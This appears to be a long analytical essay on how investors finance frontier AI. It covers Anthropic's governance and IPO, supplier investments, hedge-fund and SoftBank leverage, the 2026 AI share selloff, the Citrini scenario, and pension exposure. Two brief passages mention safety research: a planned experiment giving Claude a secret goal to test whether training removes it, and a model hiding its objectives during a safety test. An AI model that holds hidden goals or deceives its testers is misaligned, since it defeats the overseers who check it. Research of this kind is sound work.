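Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of everyone its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. This duty protects directors who delay a profitable model, but Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce it, so the public has little power over directors who release a dangerous one.

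The seven founders vote among themselves on how to use their special share, so any four of them control 50.1 per cent of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders can't lose this majority by selling new shares to the public, but it starts to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to replace it.

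In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust's members, who have no financial stake in the company, the power to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. They could replace most of the board if the directors ignored a bad review. Mowshowitz is less impressed by the trust because the founders and employees together can overrule it. He considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is also exempt from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee, and its president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee.

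The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that used to control OpenAI's capped-profit business. On paper it has more direct power over a model's release than Anthropic's trust. But it received about a quarter of OpenAI's shares in the 2025 restructuring, so its wealth depends on the company's success. A delay that protected the public could also reduce the money the foundation has for charity.

Anthropic's founders have a similar conflict. Shareholders can't outvote Amodei, but he still has reasons to care about the share price. His 245 million shares and options were worth nearly $30 billion at the 3 December closing price. He and the other founders have pledged 80 per cent of their stakes to charity, which would leave him with about $6 billion. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost him about $600 million and his charities about $2.4 billion.

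Investors can also put pressure on a company by declining to buy its shares. Anthropic can raise $50 billion by selling about 3 per cent of itself if the market values it at $1.5 trillion, but it would have to sell about 6 per cent at a valuation of $750 billion. Anthropic's lenders have more direct influence, because its notes to Broadcom become more expensive if it misses certain revenue conditions, which no founder or trustee can remove by vote.

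The draft prospectus warned that the founders and the trust might make decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests and lower the share price. Investors bought the shares anyway, at a price above the planned range. Perhaps they valued the founders' judgement more than a vote. They may also have expected that the founders would rarely give up much profit for safety.

### Whether investors make AI safer

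Investors pay for safety research that would be impossible without large models. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a plan by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger to give a version of Claude a secret goal and then see which training methods could remove it. The experiment needs a model capable of deception, and Anthropic has long argued that it must build advanced models to study their dangers.

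Customers may pay for safety too. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that such models are also needed to avoid disaster. But the safety customers want overlaps only partly with the safety needed to avoid disaster. Customers will notice if an AI agent deletes their files, but not if a model hides its objectives during a safety test, so they give companies less reason to fix the second problem.

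A stock market listing brings some safety benefits. Primack mentions the argument that a public company has to be more open about its risks. He also mentions a cynical argument that slower development would improve Anthropic's finances by reducing its spending on computing. The savings would come mostly from computing power the company hasn't yet ordered, because it can't cancel many of its existing contracts.

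David Hsu of the Wharton School made the opposing case, telling CBS News that Anthropic "is asking investors to fund a race" while admitting that AI's capabilities could outpace safety. Each funding round pays for larger computing contracts, which the company then needs more revenue to meet. According to Newmoney, Anthropic itself warned that competitive pressure and rapid growth could pull it away from its mission.

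Judging by its accounts, Anthropic could probably afford a pause for a while. Suppose it stopped releasing models and its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of about $17 billion, while its other costs didn't change. By the earlier calculation, it would lose about $33 billion in the year to September 2027, and then about $80 billion a year as its computing bills rose. The $132 billion it had before the listing would last until about the end of 2028. If revenue halved because customers left for better models, the money would last until the spring of 2028.

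Anthropic could survive a pause of a few months because of the money investors have given it. Fear of losing customers and the lead in research therefore explains better than lack of cash why the company won't slow down alone for that long. In a pause of several years, with revenue standing still, its computing contracts would exhaust its reserves unless investors supplied more money.

Google DeepMind is a partial test of how much outside investors matter. It doesn't have to raise money from them because Google pays for its research, yet it also competes to build the most capable models. This suggests that competition alone would drive much of the race to build them. But Google also uses outside money. Axios reported that it planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Google's competitors could not have spent so much without investors, and Google might have moved more slowly without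 those competitors.

Founders' beliefs are hard to separate from investors' expectations, partly because investors choose which founders to fund. A founder who wanted to study small models slowly would not have raised $141 billion. Amodei may sincerely believe that safety requires building frontier models, and investors may never have had to persuade him. But investors could still have shaped the industry by giving the most money to people who already agreed with them.

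An enforceable agreement to slow the whole industry would help show whether competition or investor pressure better explains what AI companies do. It would remove most of the risk of losing ground to rivals, but the companies would still have computing contracts and shareholders hoping for growth. If Anthropic and OpenAI then asked for exemptions or shorter delays, investor pressure would become a much more convincing explanation than competition.

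## Where the money goes

Investors influence AI most directly by choosing which companies to fund. In 2025, AI companies received 65.4 per cent of the $320 billion that investors put into US start-ups, according to the American venture capital trade association (NVCA, 2026). Worldwide, AI's share rose from about 27 per cent in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 77 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Spadek o jedną trzecią rok do roku* (2026), which cites WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

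OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion between January and September 2026, together about a third of all venture investment, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), which used figures from the data firm CB Insights. Other AI companies took 57 per cent of the rest. The average deal was worth $49.8 million and the median $3.4 million. Data firms count deals differently, so their totals vary.

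| Period | Area | Total invested | AI's share | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | United States | $320bn | 65% | NVCA |
| 2025 | World | $510bn | 53% | WIPO |
| January to September 2026 | World | $698bn | 71% | CB Insights |
| July to September 2026 | World | $159bn | 64% | Crunchbase |

Even in the third quarter, when OpenAI raised only $10 billion, 27 companies took about a third of investment, according to Crunchbase figures cited in National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026). Fundraising by venture funds is also becoming more concentrated. The ten largest raised 33 per cent of US funds' new money in 2025, up from 13 per cent in 2021.

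### Betting on the winner or on its suppliers

An investor who expects one or two companies to reach AGI first and take most of the profits has little reason to back the tenth-best company. The cost of training is another reason to fund only a few companies. If a serious attempt costs $50 billion, investors with $100 billion can pay for two, while ten companies sharing the same money would each have a fifth of what they need. Money also buys the computing power to train a better model, so investors who back the leader help keep it ahead.

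High valuations concentrate the money further. A company worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by selling 5 per cent of itself. A start-up worth $100 million that sells 20 per cent raises $20 million, so it would take 2,500 such start-ups to raise as much.

Other investors expect several companies to have equally good models, so customers will buy whichever is cheapest. Suppose an application company charges $5 for a task and pays $2 for the model. If competition halves the model's price, the application company keeps $4 instead of $3, at least until its own competitors cut their prices. If customers then use the model 50 per cent more, its maker takes in a quarter less revenue but needs 50 per cent more chips and electricity. An investor who expects this should prefer to invest in applications, chips or power rather than in the companies that train models.

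Rolfes took a position between the two. He thought that a model's lead in tests would halve every six to twelve months, but that customers who had built the model into their software would find switching expensive. Companies could then still charge different prices for models that scored almost the same in tests.

In 2026, investors moved money both towards AI infrastructure and away from it. The accounting firm KPMG found that AI investment was spreading from models to computing, data centres, chips and energy, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026). But Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital invested early in Anthropic, said in November that the firm had reduced its infrastructure holdings and asked for shares in Anthropic's listing, according to WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026).

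### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Chipmakers and cloud companies can get back the money they invest in AI companies when those companies buy their products. The table shows both companies' accounts for the earlier example, in which a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $4 billion to make.

| Step | Chipmaker | AI company |
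|---|---|---|
| 1. The chipmaker buys shares | Exchanges $10bn of cash for shares | Receives $10bn |
| 2. The AI company buys chips | Reports $10bn of revenue and $6bn of gross profit | Owns $10bn of chips |
| 3. Customers use the chips for five years | – | Reports new revenue, and $2bn a year as the cost of the chips |
| 4. New investors pay 50 per cent more for the shares | Reports a $5bn gain | Can raise more money and order more chips |

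Both companies report growth, although the chipmaker supplied all the cash in the first two steps. If the shares become worthless, the chipmaker loses the $4 billion it spent making the chips, or the full $10 billion if another customer would have paid cash for them.

In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). The two investments could cover up to half of that purchase. Nvidia's $30 billion commitment to OpenAI covers a smaller share of the computing OpenAI plans to use. Dario Amodei estimates that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so $30 billion would pay for five to seven months of the five gigawatts built on Nvidia's systems.

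Seven technology companies bought shares alongside Anthropic's stock market listing for $83 each, the same price the public paid, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

| Investor | Amount | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10bn | Cloud computing and its own AI chips |
| Nvidia | $10bn | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5bn | AI chips |
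| Broadcom | $1bn | Custom chips and networking equipment |
| Micron | $1bn | Memory chips |
| Microsoft | $1bn | Cloud computing |
| TSMC | $0.5bn | Chip manufacturing |

The private sale closed at about $26 billion, as planned. The banks used their option to buy more public shares, which increased the public offering from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion and the combined total to $119.5 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Google and AMD were meeting earlier promises to invest, so only $13.5 billion of the suppliers' money was a new commitment.

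Freedom Bunker objected that Nvidia invests in Anthropic, which then spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and that seven suppliers had limited how far the share price could fall. Investors may mistake such orders for independent demand. If suppliers stopped investing, their customers might order less, and the suppliers would lose sales just as their shares in those customers lost value.

A chipmaker that buys shares in an AI company to help it pay for chips takes more risk than a lender, because the company never has to buy back the shares, while a borrower has to repay a loan. Defenders can still compare the arrangement to ordinary vendor finance, in which a seller helps a customer pay, as when a carmaker lends someone the money for a car. Chipmakers also know the business well and may judge the risk better than a bank.

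The reply is convincing for Anthropic. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the company offered in its IPO, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX's record debut*, so it could probably have sold the suppliers' shares to someone else. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure and had revenue of $33.2 billion. Even if 30 per cent of that revenue, the top of Rolfes's range, came from related companies, the other $23 billion would have covered those costs.

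The objection is stronger for OpenAI. Amazon and Nvidia promised about two-thirds of its $122 billion round, and its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. OpenAI therefore needs investors' money to pay its bills, and much of that money comes from companies that sell it computing.

CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents out their computing power, also relied on Nvidia to complete its stock market listing in March 2025. Nvidia ordered about $250 million of the $1.5 billion of shares. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told Bloomberg that the sale would not have closed without Nvidia, but that it also needed the other investors (*CoreWeave Whipsaws After Heavily Downsized $1.5 Billion IPO*).

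### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in 2024, a 165-page essay that predicted rapid progress towards AGI and a huge need for chips, electricity and data centres. Later that year he started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). The fund gained 193 per cent after fees in 2025 and another 439 per cent in the first half of 2026.

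At the end of June the fund reported holdings of $20.2 billion. More than half was in two makers of memory chips, SanDisk and Micron, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD, BE, CRWV In Focus* (2026). The fund had reportedly borrowed enough to hold about four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own capital. It lost 67 per cent of that capital in July, a loss that a 17 per cent fall in the shares would be enough to cause with that much borrowing. Its banks demanded more collateral, and it sold most of its public shares to the hedge fund Citadel at a discount. Those shares rose 20 per cent or more on the day of the sale.

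Someone who invested in the fund at the start of 2025 still had about 5.5 times their money at the end of September 2026, but someone who invested at the start of July had lost 65 per cent. Aschenbrenner blamed the fund's borrowing rather than his forecast of AI progress, and the fund has stopped borrowing. The losses are weak evidence against the forecast, because a fund with no debt could have kept the same shares and waited.

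Aschenbrenner's largest position is now Anthropic. His fund estimated that Anthropic's run rate could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under tighter constraints, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). Reaching those figures from October's $81 billion would require growth of about 21 and 12 per cent a month respectively, compared with about 10 per cent a month between May and October. HeadTopics' *KI-Hedgefonds von Aschenbrenner verliert stark, bleibt aber profitabel* (2026) reported that Aschenbrenner also warned that superintelligence could erode the advantages of established companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

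His public holdings at the end of September were still mostly in data-centre and hardware companies. His largest shareholding was $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power. Its shares fell 58 per cent in October, although Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) noted that the fund may have sold some of its holdings by then.

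### Masayoshi Son's SoftBank

SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that Masayoshi Son runs, has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and owns about 13 per cent of it. Son said he passed up Anthropic because SoftBank was already investing in OpenAI, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). SoftBank also has a large stake in the chip designer Arm, and in August SoftBank subsidiaries leased about eight gigawatts of planned computing capacity to an OpenAI affiliate. Like Nvidia, SoftBank therefore both invests in OpenAI and supplies it.

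SoftBank raised $56.5 billion in the quarter to September, mostly by borrowing. It used part of the money to repay older loans.

| Source | Amount | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $18.0bn | In yen and foreign currencies |
| Term loan | $11.9bn | – |
| Loan linked to the value of OpenAI's shares | $10.0bn | A large fall in their value can force SoftBank to provide collateral or repay early |
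| Contracts on Intel shares | $7.4bn | SoftBank receives cash now and settles later |
| Additional loan against Arm shares | $5.0bn | A fall in Arm's shares can require cash or early repayment |
| Borrowing against a SoftBank technology fund's assets | $4.2bn | – |

SoftBank's debt was 15.9 per cent of the value of its holdings by its own adjusted measure, and it aims to keep that figure below 25 per cent in normal times. If its debt didn't change, its holdings could lose about 36 per cent of their value before it reached that limit. Aschenbrenner's fund, with about three dollars of debt for every four dollars of shares, had far less room for losses. But SoftBank can't sell its OpenAI shares on a stock exchange if lenders ask for cash.

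At the end of September, before its last $10 billion payment, SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion, about $45 billion more than it had paid. *SoftBank Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that this valuation was still based on the price from March. SoftBank also reported a quarterly loss of about $7 billion, including $3.7 billion from changing its plans to buy power equipment for data centres. By 10 November, its shares had fallen by more than half since June, Lee reported in *SoftBank posts $7 bn loss as US data centre costs mount*.

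### The shift to debt

Large technology companies used to pay for data centres mainly from their profits. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year until 2024. They sold about $108 billion in 2025 and $277 billion in 2026 up to 11 November, according to Fitch Ratings figures in *KI-Anleihen* (2026). The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* put the 2026 total higher, at $370.7 billion, about a fifth of all bonds that US companies with good credit ratings had sold that year. Estimates of all AI-related debt issued in 2026 run from $599 billion to more than $680 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

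Lenders have less to gain from AGI than shareholders do. Someone who lends $100 for a year at 6 per cent gets back $106 whether the borrower does fairly well or builds AGI, but could lose the whole $100 if the borrower fails. A venture investor can accept a 90 per cent chance of failure if success pays enough, but a lender can't. As AI companies rely more on debt, they have to convince lenders, who care mostly about the worst outcomes. Matt Brill, who manages corporate bond investments at Invesco, suggested in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine the pace of the AI revolution.

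### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply after the Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October. Rising interest rates had already made borrowing more expensive. In November, Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centres, won both chambers of Congress. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5 per cent, its worst day in 19 months, and a fund of semiconductor shares dropped 12 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity the United States expected to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

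By 25 November an index of chip shares was more than 43 per cent below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). Shares in companies that had borrowed heavily fell furthest. Cabot Wealth's *AI Stocks Have Crashed, Now What?* (2026) put CoreWeave about 74 per cent and Oracle more than 60 per cent below their highs. AI shares partly recovered at the end of the month, and the Nasdaq finished November down 3.8 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*.

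The fall doesn't show that investors had stopped expecting AGI, because many of their worries were about borrowing costs and permission to build. AMD's shares fell even though its data-centre sales had more than doubled. Slower construction could delay AGI, but it could also make companies' existing computing power more valuable.

Some AI companies could still raise very large sums. The bond sales in the table come from *KI-Anleihen*, and OpenAI's figures from Lee.

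| Company | Money raised | Terms or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $119.5bn from shares | Sold above its planned price range |
| Meta | $25bn and €9bn from bonds | Paid 2.2 percentage points more than the US government on a bond due in 2056, up from about 1.3 on a similar bond in April |
| Microsoft | $25bn from bonds | – |
| Oracle | $10bn from bonds | Insuring its debt against default had cost a record 3.25 per cent a year in October |
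| OpenAI | About $11bn from shares by 10 November | Had sought $30bn at a higher valuation |

CoreWeave faced much worse terms, with its bonds due in 2031 yielding almost 18 per cent in late November. If a safe bond pays 5 per cent and CoreWeave's lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, an 18 per cent yield compensates them for about a one-in-six chance of default each year. Some of the yield probably compensates them for bearing risk, beyond covering their expected losses, so they may think default is less likely than that. CoreWeave could hardly build profitably with new loans at that rate.

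### Whether AI took money from other uses

AI's share of venture investment has grown, but funding for other start-ups has also increased. CB Insights found that total investment roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, while investment in AI rose to 2.8 times its previous level. Those figures imply that start-ups outside AI received about $203 billion, up from roughly $170 billion a year earlier.

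The number of deals fell, however. In the same data, deals outside AI dropped by about 16 per cent, which suggests that small companies found it harder to raise money. AI deals also dropped, by 21 per cent, so investors were choosing fewer companies in both groups. Financial technology followed the same pattern in the first half of 2026, raising 23 per cent more money in 26 per cent fewer rounds, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

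newmoney's *KPMG* (2026) reported KPMG's conclusion that investors were more selective about start-ups outside AI, robotics and defence. AI is only one possible reason. The number of first-time US venture funds fell from 457 in 2021 to 101 in 2025, but 2021 was a boom year with very low interest rates. Few companies have gone public since, so many investors are still waiting to get their money back and have less to put into new funds.

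Much of the money invested in AI would not otherwise have gone to other start-ups. The National Venture Capital Association estimated that hedge funds, state investment funds, corporations and similar investors supplied at least $80 billion to $100 billion of US venture investment in 2025. Without OpenAI, Nvidia would probably have bought back its own shares or invested elsewhere in computing, instead of funding new medicines.

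AI companies have had to pay higher interest on their bonds than other borrowers. In September they paid about 1.15 percentage points more than the US government, compared with 0.78 for companies in general, according to *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026). Companies outside AI had plenty of willing lenders. When the insurance broker Aon borrowed $13.5 billion that month, investors offered more than $65 billion.

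Companies outside AI may still be paying more to borrow because of AI. Cloud companies and data-centre developers accounted for about a third of the worldwide increase in bond sales in the first ten months of 2026, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026), and they compete with governments for the same savings. If their borrowing raised all yields by 0.1 percentage points, a company outside AI would pay another $1 million a year on a $1 billion loan. The gap between its yield and the government's wouldn't change, so comparing those gaps can't rule out that AI borrowing has raised other companies' costs.

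AI companies also compete with other businesses for equipment. Intel gave a disappointing forecast in October because of a shortage of memory chips. SoftBank reserved factory capacity for power-generation equipment that it later decided it didn't need. While that capacity was reserved, other buyers may have had to wait or pay more, even if they had no trouble raising money.

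## How investors' claims shape public expectations

Companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars based on forecasts that nobody can check for years. In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the sociologist Jens Beckert called such forecasts "fictional expectations". He argued that when the future is too uncertain to calculate, people settle on a believable story about it, which may turn out to be right, and act as if it were true. For example, an investor can calculate the break-even chance for Safe Superintelligence exactly, but only after imagining the company being worth $5 trillion.

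A related field, the sociology of expectations, studies how a shared story can help bring about the future it describes. Suppose a chip factory is profitable only if companies build data centres, a data centre only if it can get electricity, and a power station only if data centres buy its output. Nobody would build one of these alone, but if all the owners expect AI to grow, they build at the same time and each investment makes the others profitable. Moore's law, a 1965 prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, held partly because chipmakers and their suppliers used it to plan.

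The sociologist Harro van Lente observed that a promise tends to become a requirement once enough people accept it. A company that has told investors what its next model will do has to deliver that model, and its rivals have to keep up.

Belief can attract only money and effort, though. If every investor had backed a training method that didn't work, their money would have built data centres without producing the AI.

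### Stories, money and better models

In *Narrative power in the AI era* (2025), Ashu Garg, a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, applied a similar idea to AI. He described a loop in which a story attracts capital, the capital pays for more capable AI, and more capable AI makes the story stronger. He argued that the story changed in 2025, when companies that had talked about AGI began to talk about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. In his account, superintelligence can justify investment indefinitely because, unlike AGI, it has no finishing line even in theory. He also thought the new story helped with hiring, since a "superintelligence lab" at Meta would appeal to top researchers far more than a project to improve advertising.

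Garg has a financial interest in the subject, because Foundation Capital invests in start-ups and gains when other investors believe in them. But Garg also warned that the loop slows down if any part of it fails. That warning fits what happened to OpenAI in the autumn, when customers disliked GPT-6.2, revenue stopped growing, and the company raised about $15 billion after seeking $30 billion.

The loop could also run for a while on the story alone. Suppose an AI company raises $10 billion, trains a model that customers barely use, and then raises $20 billion by promising that the next one will be much better. Its valuation has risen and it has more computing power, so it looks successful. To tell whether the story has outrun the technology, an outsider has to look at things that investors' enthusiasm can't produce by itself:

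- how well new models do on tasks chosen before the models existed;
- whether customers who aren't also investors pay more, and keep paying;
- whether companies use the computing power they have bought;
- whether dated forecasts come true without a change in what the words mean.

Forecasts about AI often lack a clear test for whether they came true. Garg quoted Sam Altman's prediction that the first AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025. An agent that can replace an employee would meet that prediction, but a tool that helps a programmer for ten minutes might also meet it.

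Companies can also change their goal before they reach it. Garg thought companies replaced AGI with superintelligence as their goal because AI had already matched people on a broad range of tests, including reading comprehension and competition mathematics. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and no system in 2025 could do most of that work. The change was a sign of progress by Garg's definition, but by OpenAI's, the company changed its goal before reaching it.

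Another warning sign is when businesses with little connection to AI start calling themselves AI companies. CNA's *AI selloff has investors scrambling to measure their true exposure* reported in November 2026 that David's Bridal, a wedding-dress chain, planned to list its AI wedding-planning business on the stock market. The plan shows how much investors will pay for the AI label, but it is weak evidence about companies such as Anthropic that sell AI on a large scale.

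### The Citrini scenario

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a 7,000-word essay written as a memo from June 2028. In the preface, which OODA Loop reprinted under the same title, they called the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and asked what would happen if optimism about AI turned out to be right and that was bad for investors.

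In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI. The dismissed workers buy less, which puts pressure on profits, so companies automate further. By 2028, US unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 index has fallen 38 per cent. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the scenario's name for the result, "Ghost GDP", meaning output that enriches the owners of computing power but never reaches ordinary consumers. Borrowers who once earned high salaries default on their mortgages, and software companies default on their loans because customers build their own software with AI.

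The social media post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). US shares fell on Monday. The index figures in the table come from CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026), and the company figures come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

| Index or company | Change on 23 February | Reported reasons |
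|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | –1.0% | New tariffs and fears about AI |
| Dow Jones | –1.7% | The same |
| IBM | –13.1% | News that Claude can help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language |
| KKR, an investment firm | –8.9% | Its software companies might lose business to AI |
| Capital One | –8.8% | AI might reduce spending by people with high incomes |
| American Express | –7.2% | The same |

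Investors had many other worries. On Saturday President Trump had raised a planned tariff on imports from 10 to 15 per cent, after the Supreme Court ruled against his earlier tariffs. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, also pointed to the danger of a war with Iran. The investment firm Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals the week before, which was already hurting similar firms. IBM's fall had a separate explanation, which also concerned AI.

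We can't separate the effects of the tariff and the essay by timing, because both were public before the market opened. Sosnick (2026), of the broker Interactive Brokers, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose before it fell. Which companies' shares investors sold is better evidence. A tariff on goods gave them little obvious reason to sell American Express, but the essay had specifically warned about payment companies.

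Even if the essay caused the whole fall, investors didn't need to believe much of it. If they had thought a 38 per cent crash was 2.6 percentage points more likely than before, that alone would have lowered prices by 1 per cent. According to Claims Journal (2026), shares rose 1.1 per cent on Tuesday, partly because Anthropic said it planned to work with existing businesses. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the earlier fall might have been the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction.

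Claims about a real model can also move prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compared the effects of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after early usage figures and outside analyses had come out. Market commentators attributed part of the reaction to claims about how cheaply DeepSeek had trained the model, rather than to what it could do. Investors reacted to Kimi K3 almost at once. A lot of other news came out in both periods, so these cases have the same weakness as the Citrini episode.

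### What economists said about the scenario

Most economists who replied thought the scenario was wrong about spending. Suppose AI replaces workers who spent $90 billion a year and who then spend only $50 billion. Total demand falls only if the people who gain from the employers' savings don't spend the other $40 billion. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that demand would collapse only if workers lost their income and the owners of capital spent none of theirs. Companies' investment in new data centres also counts as spending.

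Flight also doubted that AI could replace workers so quickly. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 per cent on a year earlier. If companies automated much more work, they would need far more computing power, and its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. How long people stayed cheaper would depend on how fast companies could build data centres and make AI more efficient, so the higher price could delay the scenario without ruling it out.

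Paul Krugman accepted that AI might wipe out some industries, as streaming did to video rental shops, but couldn't think of a case in which that had caused a general crisis. He made one exception, for a situation in which the people and companies that lose from AI have large debts and may have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. Krugman saw no evidence of this, but Citrini described such a situation, with defaults on mortgages and software loans. The two sides therefore disagree less about economic theory than about how much debt the losers would have and how fast they would lose their incomes.

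Some investors thought a milder version of Citrini's scenario was plausible. Lichtenberg reported that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in Britain's industrial revolution when output per person grew but wages didn't. Total spending can hold up in such a period while most workers gain nothing. Claims Journal reported that Salman Ahmed of Fidelity International expected politicians to protect displaced workers long before unemployment reached the level in Citrini's scenario.

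Other replies were mostly dismissive. The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) quoted the economics blogger Noah Smith, who called the essay a "scary bedtime story". Yet the essay starts from an assumption that many AI investors share, that AI will soon do most office work. Investors who count wages as a market for AI are describing the same event from the seller's point of view.

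### How the public came to own AI shares

Anthropic reserved up to 20 per cent of the shares in its stock market listing for individuals, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a typical listing, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Is Reserving Up to 20% of Its IPO for Retail Investors* (2026). Individuals ordered $115 billion to $120 billion of shares and received about 15 per cent of the offering, according to Hughes, in *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX*. That comes to $12 billion to $14 billion, roughly a tenth of what they ordered. More than 360,000 people applied through the broker Robinhood, and each got at least one share.

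People who save through index funds don't choose which companies they invest in, because the fund has to hold whatever is in its index. In May 2026 Nasdaq changed its rules so that a very large company can join the Nasdaq 100 after 15 trading days instead of about three months, according to MoneySense's *When will Anthropic be added to index ETFs?*. Nasdaq also stopped requiring that at least 10 per cent of a company's shares be available to trade. SpaceX joined less than a month after its listing, and by 10 November it made up 2.9 per cent of the index, or $290 of every $10,000 in a fund that tracks it.

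The broker Berenberg expected index funds to buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in its first month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*. Another firm, Intropic, thought the funds might buy up to 29 per cent of the shares sold in the listing. Mafinyani (2026), in *Privatising the upside, indexing the downside*, objected that the funds have to buy regardless of price, and that Nasdaq changed its rules just as SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list. Mafinyani thought the forced buying looked like a substitute for investors' independent judgement of what the companies are worth.

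There is a reasonable argument for admitting one of the country's largest companies to an index quickly, because an index that leaves it out is a poor measure of the market. Under the old rules, index funds would still have bought SpaceX and Anthropic, but only after a few months of trading, which would have given other investors time to study the accounts and settle on a price. Anthropic's share price swung so widely in its first weeks that a fund's savers could gain or lose a lot depending on the day the fund had to buy.

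Pension funds expose even more people to AI shares. UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ* reported an estimate by the Equable Institute, an American research group, that US state and local pension funds held $578 billion to $707 billion of AI-related shares in June 2026. That was 9 to 11 per cent of their assets, excluding private investments. The institute said little of this was a deliberate bet on AI. The funds owned the whole market, which AI companies had come to dominate.

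If those shares fell by 40 per cent, the funds would lose $231 billion to $283 billion. They were already about $1.13 trillion short of what they need to pay future pensions, according to Equable figures cited by Campbell in *Public Pension Watch*, so the shortfall would grow by a fifth to a quarter. Taxpayers might then have to contribute more. Such losses can happen quickly. CalPERS, which provides pensions for California's public employees, held Nvidia shares in June that were worth about $11 billion at their October peak and $5.8 billion on 20 November, if it still owned them all. It had sold about 40 per cent of its Nvidia shares in the first half of the year, which limited its loss.

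Mary Pat Campbell answered that pension funds hold AI companies in about the same proportion as the stock market, so the risk isn't specific to them. She is right about the cause, but pensioners are still exposed to it. A fund can avoid the risk only by choosing to hold a smaller proportion of AI shares than the market, and its managers will look bad if those shares keep rising.

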